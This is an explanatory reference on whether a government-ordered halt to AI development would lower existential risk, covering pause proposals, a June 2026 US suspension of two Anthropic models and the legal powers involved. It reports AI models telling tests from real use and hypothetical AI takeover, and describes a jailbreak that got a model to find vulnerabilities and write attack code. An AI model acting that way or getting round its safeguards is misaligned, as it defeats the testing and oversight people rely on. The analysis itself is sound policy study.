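# Would a Government-Ordered Halt to AI Development Raise or Lower Existential Risk?

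## What is an executive halt to AI development?

An executive halt to AI development is an order by a president, a minister or a government agency that stops some work on artificial intelligence, or some use of it, without a new law. The US government issued a small one in June 2026, when it suspended two models made by the developer Anthropic. People who want a far larger halt mostly do so because they think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Others share this worry but oppose a halt, or at least one by decree, because they expect it to make the outcome worse. Much of this disagreement depends on which kinds of AI work or use would stop.

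### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers spend weeks or months feeding the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems,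 write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Once a model is trained, the company can use it internally, often without outsiders knowing much about it. It can also sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it. A ban on release would therefore still let the company use its best model internally. Running a trained model, called inference, also takes chips, and it takes more now that models work through long intermediate steps before answering. A ban on new training would still allow inference on existing models.

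Governments that legally distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones have usually done so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the research group Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of that compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more compute reliably meant a stronger model. That link has since weakened because developers now get large gains from post-training and from distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. Even so, a halt that works by limiting compute would probably need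 to keep lowering the limit.

### Why some researchers see an existential risk

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. The case for existential risk starts from how little of this research is finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes a version of this argument. A model acquires its goals in training, and nobody can yet identify those goals by inspecting the network. Competition pushes companies to let models work for longer with less supervision. If a system far outperformed people in every strategically important field, acted on its own and pursued goals its developers didn't intend, it could take control from humanity, and Barnett and Scher think extinction would be the likely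 result. They think dangerous systems could arrive in the 2020s and that alignment research may take decades.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI alignment for more than twenty years, argued in TIME magazine in March 2023 that we can't learn from a failure with superhuman intelligence the way engineers learn from mistakes in other fields, because nobody would survive it.

Barnett and Scher also list catastrophes that could happen even if AI never turns against humans, including misuse by terrorists, war between great powers, and a stable global dictatorship. The last two are directly relevant to halts because a government could provoke a war or gather a dangerous amount of power while enforcing one.

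The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Its evidence stops in December 2025, and models have advanced a lot since. Yudkowsky thinks that under present conditions everyone will die. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he also thought that a world that never gets AI has a more than even chance of disaster or steep decline within a century. His second estimate gives even people who take the first seriously a reason to care how long a halt lasts.

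### What people mean by a pause

Alexander's essay reviews a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, and sorts their positions into five groups. A simple pause stops the biggest training runs for a fixed period, such as six months. A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the careful developers' lead. If China is two years behind, the pause lasts slightly less than two years. A regulatory pause stops frontier work until a government has an agency able to examine new models. A total stop has no planned end, and appeals to people who expect AI systems to deceive the regulator or to be dangerous even during testing. The fifth group wanted no pause. Its advocate, Nora Belrose, predicted that a pause would lead to illegal labs, cause the least cautious researchers to leave, and create hostility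 between countries that paused and countries that did not.

Holly Elmore, who leads protests for a pause, objected that Alexander's distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one came from opponents of a pause. Elmore wrote to him that most campaigners want a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or regulation might be put in place.

The sorting works well for purpose and length. It is less useful for distinguishing who gives the order, which is what sets an executive halt apart from other halts. A surgical pause, for example, could be the private decision of one leading lab. Five dimensions separate the proposals more finely: who orders the halt, what stops, where it applies, how long it lasts and what ends it.

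Proposals for a halt differ in which activities they would stop and where. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals from AI Futures Project, includes a rule that companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would end training but keep existing products on sale. Another option would let companies keep training but use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, which would mainly slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI. Barnett and Scher think a halt only in the US might be enough for a short time if the US lead is large, but that China would also have to stop if the lead is small.

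A pause is a halt of any length that is meant to end, either on a set date or once a condition is met. A date is easy to check but is unrelated to progress on the alignment problem. A condition can track that progress, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* uses conditions, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

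### Three proposals side by side

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The labs did not pause, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

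Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the request was too small. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his plan, states would shut down the large chip clusters, track every chip sold, and lower the legal ceiling on training compute as methods improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. In a later addendum, he insisted that he was calling for laws and a treaty, and that the difference between lawful and unlawful force matters.

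The third case is hypothetical: one president orders American companies to stop frontier training for two years.

| | March 2023 letter | Yudkowsky's halt | Two-year presidential order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | The labs, or governments if the labs fail to act | An alliance of states, by law and treaty | One president, under existing powers |
| What stops | Training beyond GPT-4's level | All large training runs and chip clusters | Frontier training, as far as older statutes reach |
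| Where | All key developers | Worldwide, non-signatories included | The United States, plus whatever it controls abroad |
| How long | At least six months | Indefinitely | Two years on paper |
| What ends it | Mainly the calendar | No date; in effect, a solution to alignment | The date, or earlier a court, Congress or a successor |

### Why executive orders are a separate case

An executive halt is attractive because it can be imposed quickly, which matters a lot to someone who thinks dangerous systems are months away. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that a president with the authority to issue an order does not have to wait for Congress to pass a law or for an agency to finish making rules.

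*Executive Orders* (Richards 2021) traces the authority for an executive order to the president's own constitutional powers and powers that Congress has delegated. Courts can review whether an order stays within them. Without a new AI law, a president has to base the halt on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. An order also cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated, which limits a serious halt because it needs inspectors.

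What one president signs, the next can revoke. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule that federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. AI policy has already moved in this way. President Biden's AI order is defunct, and in June 2026 President Trump issued one asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported it as a sharp change of course by the same administration. (A request for time to look at a model is not a halt.)

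A two-year order signed after the midpoint of a four-year term would extend into the next term. Companies that expect the successor to lift the order have strong reason to keep their chips, staff and training plans ready.

### A test for net risk

Speed counts in favour of an executive halt and fragility counts against it, so some way of setting them against each other is necessary. The following inequality is this reference's own device. A halt lowers existential risk if

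**p × u × R > L + O + C + B**

R is the existential risk, in percentage points, that the halt removes if it lasts as planned and people use the time well. The chance that it lasts as planned is p, and u is the chance that people use the time well if it lasts. The terms on the right are the dangers the halt adds. L is the danger from relocation, the movement of work to less careful places. O is the danger from overhang, the unused capacity in chips or methods that builds up during a pause and that developers could exploit all at once afterwards. C is the danger from concentrated power, and B is the danger from backlash, such as a public or industry that resists later safety measures.

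The right-hand side isn't reduced for the chance that the halt fails, because each term is already an expected harm and a halt that collapses early can still do damage. For example, researchers who moved abroad in the first months may not come back after a court strikes down the order.

The AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover and that a good domestic regime of risk limits could cut this to around 40%. Suppose that a halt, which is a different policy, could also remove 35 percentage points. If there is a 50% chance that the halt holds and a 50% chance that people then use the time well, it removes just under 9 points of risk on average, and it is worth having only if it adds less risk than that. With Alexander's starting figure of 20% and the same odds, the halt removes at most 5 points, even if a successful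 one would eliminate the entire risk.

David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate, was convinced afterward that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions rather than values, according to a quote in Astral Codex Ten. The inequality can include predictions about both AI and governments. A statute or treaty would probably have a higher p than a presidential order, but it would take longer to enact or ratify, and R would be smaller if dangerous systems already existed when the halt began.

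## What happened when the US government suspended two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Access came back in stages, and by 1 July the public could use Fable 5 again. The US government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. The episode is the nearest thing to a test of an executive halt.

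### From release to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company thought it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the programme strained relations with the government. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, Anthropic later added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

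On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, in the hope that someone who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless material. Getting past a model's safeguards is called jailbreaking. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range.

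Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

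A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to senior officials that afternoon, asked for more time and information, and did not agree to withdraw either model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm.

The letter formally required Anthropic to get a government licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Commerce most likely sent an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without prior rulemaking. Lawyers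 dispute whether export law covers people who merely use a model over the internet. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 pm, while Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

### A grave flaw or a narrow one

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the post point by point in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks said that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the wrong people get access to Mythos's hacking abilities. According to him, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government found a jailbreak, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or pull the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the control reluctantly and would lift it once Anthropic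 dealt with the problem. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for promoting the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and then calling a hole in the guardrails minor.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic later ran a more detailed comparison, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration attack. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model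 jailbreak-proof, so withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases by frontier companies.

The public evidence about the finding favours Anthropic. Its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government never published a technical case against it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had simply asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's paraphrase of the government's view, written while the two were reconciling, so it deserves a bit less weight than it might seem to.

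The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic considered the model too risky to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, a comparable danger from another technology might well lead the government to intervene. Mowshowitz notes that before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, argued that an attacker might not need a universal jailbreak, and could switch from one narrow jailbreak to the next as each stopped working. Amazon's finding doesn't settle whether the worry is justified, because it unlocked nothing that weaker models lacked.

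It is also unclear how much the jailbreak influenced the decision. Reuters obtained the letter, in which Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). That concern fits the earlier quarrel over the Glasswing list at least as well as it fits Amazon's report. Some suspected retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

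An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a self-described low-confidence post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence against that claim. In tests by the UK institute, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of expert-level vulnerability tasks and Mythos solved 69%, a difference within the margin of error.

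Accounts of the phone calls between the White House and Anthropic conflict. A senior White House official described export controls as a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate, while a person close to the company said it was given a 90-minute deadline and no details. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's *The Once and Future Fable #2* suggested that both accounts could be honest descriptions of the same afternoon.

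### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

Part of the problem was that nobody had defined what would count as a fix. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails no user could bypass, which many AI security experts consider currently impossible. Mowshowitz had anticipated this problem on the first weekend. He wrote that Anthropic could block one particular technique by Monday morning if that was what the government wanted, but that no company could guarantee protection against all similar jailbreaks.

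Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. This narrow fix was enough for the government to reopen access, which it did in two steps.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
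| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence-free for US organisations on a government list, and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June to 1 July | Controls lifted, then open worldwide | Controls lifted; Anthropic coordinates wider access with the government |

Lutnick attached terms to both steps. In his letter of 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In return for the full lifting of restrictions on 30 June, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic didn't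 meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised government testers earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised computing power for government research and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Much of this built on existing cooperation, but the commitments go far beyond repairing one flaw. Anthropic agreed to them while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best product.

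### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

In late June, before the restrictions on Anthropic had ended, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners got access at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving customers one by one, Quartz (2026) reported.

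OpenAI complied, but in its 26 June announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to this kind of government access process becoming the long-term default. It argued that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch.

No order compelled any of this. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official cited Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models. The official may be right about the law, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models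 within hours of declining a request. A person familiar with that case had already predicted to Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House." A government that has used such a power once may therefore rarely need to use it again.

### What carries over to a larger halt

The shutdown came roughly a day after Jassy's call to Bessent and less than five hours after the letter. Commerce needed no new law, and Anthropic obeyed an order it considered wrong. Some of this would carry over to a broader halt, since other leading US developers also have a lot to lose from criminal penalties. But Anthropic could comply so quickly because it controlled access to the models. The same letter would not have stopped people from using model weights that were already public, and it had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce everything in Amazon's report.

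As far as outsiders know, the decision rested on a report from one company's researchers and some conversations, which is thin evidence for a decision of this size. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that all the reporting pointed to senior White House officials and none of it to experts at CAISI or the National Security Agency. Whether a model can find a given software flaw is relatively easy to check, because anyone with the report can try the same request on another model. A halt over existential risk would depend on judgments about what goals a model has, or what it might do when nobody is testing it, and there is no comparably simple check for those. Since officials couldn't agree with a developer about the software flaw question, they would probably struggle to make these judgments.

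The reopening has been better received. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles the power to halt dangerous systems, describes restoring access in stages, conditioned on evidence, and notes that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this step. Evidence did matter here, since access returned after Anthropic had trained a better classifier. But the exit condition, meaning the evidence or decision that would end the suspension, was worked out in private talks after the suspension had begun. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the lifting as one more reversal in a policy that has had many. Anthropic could train a classifier against a known technique in about two weeks, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for alignment, so a halt that waited for it would have no similarly quick way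 to end.

Beyond this, we can learn little from the case about a long or general halt. The order restricted access to two finished models for under three weeks. It didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones, and OpenAI launched a stronger model in the meantime. So the case provides no evidence about whether researchers would use a real pause well or how much unused capacity would build up during one.

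The order came closest to restricting AI development by cutting off Anthropic's foreign employees from tools that speed up research. Dean Ball, a policy commentator, joked that this was plausibly the first regulation, though an accidental one, of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The effect was probably modest. The Effective Altruism Forum post gives estimates of the speed-up from Mythos that range from 1.55 times to 4 times, the latter an informal estimate, and staff could still use Opus 4.8.

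The suspension also provides little evidence that a halt would last. Rozenshtein noted on 15 June that Anthropic and the government both wanted it over quickly, the government because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry. A two-year halt to frontier training would have to withstand pressure to end it from every large developer at once, and from their customers and investors.

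### How people worried about existential risk read it

Mowshowitz gives the most developed reading in his second post on the affair, *The Once And Future Fable #2*. He calls the order a terrible precedent that damages trust in American AI and the rule of law, but he also sees a benefit, possibly a large one. Nobody can now say that governments will never act, he argues, because this one did something that almost no safety advocate had dared to propose, despite the great economic and political damage. He concludes that people should work out now how to pause AI or withdraw a model properly, because otherwise a government will do it badly when the need arises.

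He also criticizes Anthropic for not taking Fable down when officials would not change their position, although he thinks Amodei was right about the jailbreak. The company could have explained that it was responding to a possible security concern and made its case afterwards. That would have set a precedent that developers withdraw a model when the government asks. Such a precedent seems sensible if officials mostly raise real concerns, but much less so if they learn that any concern is enough to get a model withdrawn.

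The Center for AI Safety was more hopeful, suggesting that a government willing to block models over hacking could also prohibit other hazardous work, such as fully automating AI development. One commenter in *philipreal's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, wrote that the order had lowered their P(doom), their estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, because it showed that a government would pull a frontier model at short notice. After reading the argument that the order was retaliation against one company, the commenter added that, if so, their estimate would go up. The GPT-5.6 delay two weeks later is some evidence against the retaliation theory, because it shows that the administration was willing to restrict Anthropic's main competitor too, although it made a request to OpenAI and threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

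Still, officials acted over hacking by hostile states, a threat that national security agencies have handled for decades. It doesn't follow that they would act over a model that might escape human control, particularly if the only evidence was an ambiguous test result.

Others thought the order had made things worse. The Effective Altruism Forum post argued that it slowed the developer most concerned with safety and punished Anthropic for warning the government about its own model. Commenters on LessWrong saw the order as a test of how people would react to political control of AI, or expected developers to hide their work from officials. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as a licensing regime, but "not the one anyone asked for". In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, complained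 that a single letter had been enough to turn a model off, although the industry has reviews, tests and benchmarks for turning one on.

For anyone who expects to need a halt later, the main harm from the June order may be to the government's credibility. Officials declared an emergency over a flaw that, based on the public evidence, weaker models shared, so the next warning will be easier to dismiss. Mowshowitz thought it possible, though unlikely, that the White House had been right about the threat. He warned against assuming that the company will be right next time, because he expects that some developer will one day insist a model is fine and be badly wrong.

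## Can a US president lawfully order a long pause?

Probably no existing law lets a president ban all training runs in the United States above a set compute threshold for two years. A president can restrict foreigners' access to some American AI technology and can require developers to report what they are training. It is much harder to justify stopping an American company from training a model on its own chips with American staff.

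In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laws that might let the government track and license AI chips, training and release. They deliberately included implausible candidates and still concluded that existing powers could not support a complete system. A two-year ban would be simpler to run than a licensing system, since nobody would have to decide which models to approve. But it would restrict developers more, so courts would probably be no more likely to accept it.

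### The limits on any presidential order

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving the president this kind of power.

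Courts still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on circumstances. The president's power is weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress, because the president can then rely only on powers that the Constitution puts beyond Congress's control.

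The training ban would be legally safest if a statute covered it. Otherwise the president would have to rely on Congress's silence about AI training and on the office's own military and foreign-affairs powers. Truman made a similar argument when he seized steel mills to supply troops in the Korean War, and he lost in the Supreme Court in 1952. The majority held that he had made law, which is Congress's job. Government lawyers could correctly say that human extinction is a far graver threat than a steel shortage, but that would not answer the majority's objection, which did not depend on doubting the emergency.

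A statute with broad wording may not be enough either. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an old law gives the executive a power of vast economic and political significance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A president would therefore justify a halt on grounds of national security and foreign threats, but that argument would be weaker because the order would mostly restrict what American companies do at home.

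### Export controls and the June 2026 directive

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad, which it does through the Export Administration Regulations. A training run in Texas exports nothing, so neither the Act nor the regulations give Commerce an obvious way to ban it.

Commerce could still make the run harder. Weights are technology, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a deemed export, and Commerce could refuse the licence. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. It would also be a poorly targeted halt, because the effect on each lab would depend on its employees' citizenship.

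The main example of how far Commerce thinks these powers go is the June directive, which cut off foreign users and so led Anthropic to switch off two models. Commerce issued it as an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly, for instance to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters are private and often come before a broader public rule. Commerce had never before applied one to every foreign national in the world.

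The letter became public on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the two provisions the letter cited fit it poorly. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation about military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter also covered people from everywhere else, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This seems the better basis, because the statute's examples of interim controls include informing a person that they need a licence.

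Both provisions face the same difficulty because using a model over the internet may not be an export. The regulations define a deemed export as a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a release of the model's technology.

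Commerce could respond that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because AI developers already use distillation routinely and a court might consider it more practical than reverse engineering.

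Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the directive had a plausible legal basis. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack software is controlled. If Fable 5 gives a foreigner that kind of information, the answer itself could be an export. This avoids the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, the letter named the two models, not a category of answers. Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, since otherwise there would be little reason to block the harmless ones.

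Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use, although a bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

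Commerce can probably control weights and perhaps some dangerous outputs. A ban on all use by foreigners would be hard to justify under the regulations, and the two-year training ban would be even harder.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. Before using it, a president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block or regulate transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

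In some ways this authority is broader than export control. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services. But if the fear is that an American company's next model will escape control, the threat is domestic. Government lawyers could look for a foreign interest in the company's investors or customers, or argue that foreign spies would steal the model. Those arguments might support restrictions on particular deals, but it would be hard to use them to justify a ban on training by everyone, especially after the tariff ruling.

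IEEPA's Berman Amendment also stops presidents from using the law to regulate the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. A model's answers are arguably informational materials, so this is a serious obstacle to cutting off foreign users. The amendment matters less for the training ban, because a company that trains a model privately is not sending information to anyone. A declared emergency also ends after a year unless the president renews it, so a two-year halt would need at least one renewal.

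Bullock and colleagues mention a more obscure emergency power, § 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the government to seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including computers and servers. They think a president is unlikely to use it for AI. It seems closer to a shutdown power than anything in IEEPA, but Congress wrote it mainly with radio in mind, and a court applying the major questions doctrine would surely take that into account.

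### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress has since widened "national defense" to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. But according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the original seven titles expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, and the other three remain. The Act therefore gives a president no general power to take over a data centre.

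| Title | What it permits | Possible use in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| I | Putting defence contracts first, making companies accept them, and allocating materials, services and facilities | Limiting the chips and data centres available for training |
| III | Subsidies, loans and purchases to expand supply | Paying for safety research or secure facilities |
| VII | Collecting information from industry, and approving voluntary agreements that would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law | Reports on large training runs, or legal cover for a pause that developers agree on |

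Only the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act could plausibly support a compulsory halt. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian production (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Presidents have barely used it since, so few courts have ruled on what it covers.

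Critics of Biden's 2023 AI order, which used the Act to make developers report on training and safety tests, said the Act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues consider that argument legally dubious. The Korean War example supports Bullock and colleagues, since rationing copper left civilian factories with less of it. But officials rationed copper because they needed it for weapons, whereas nobody would need the chips for defence under the training ban. The government would have to argue that keeping chips from being used for training itself contributes to national defence.

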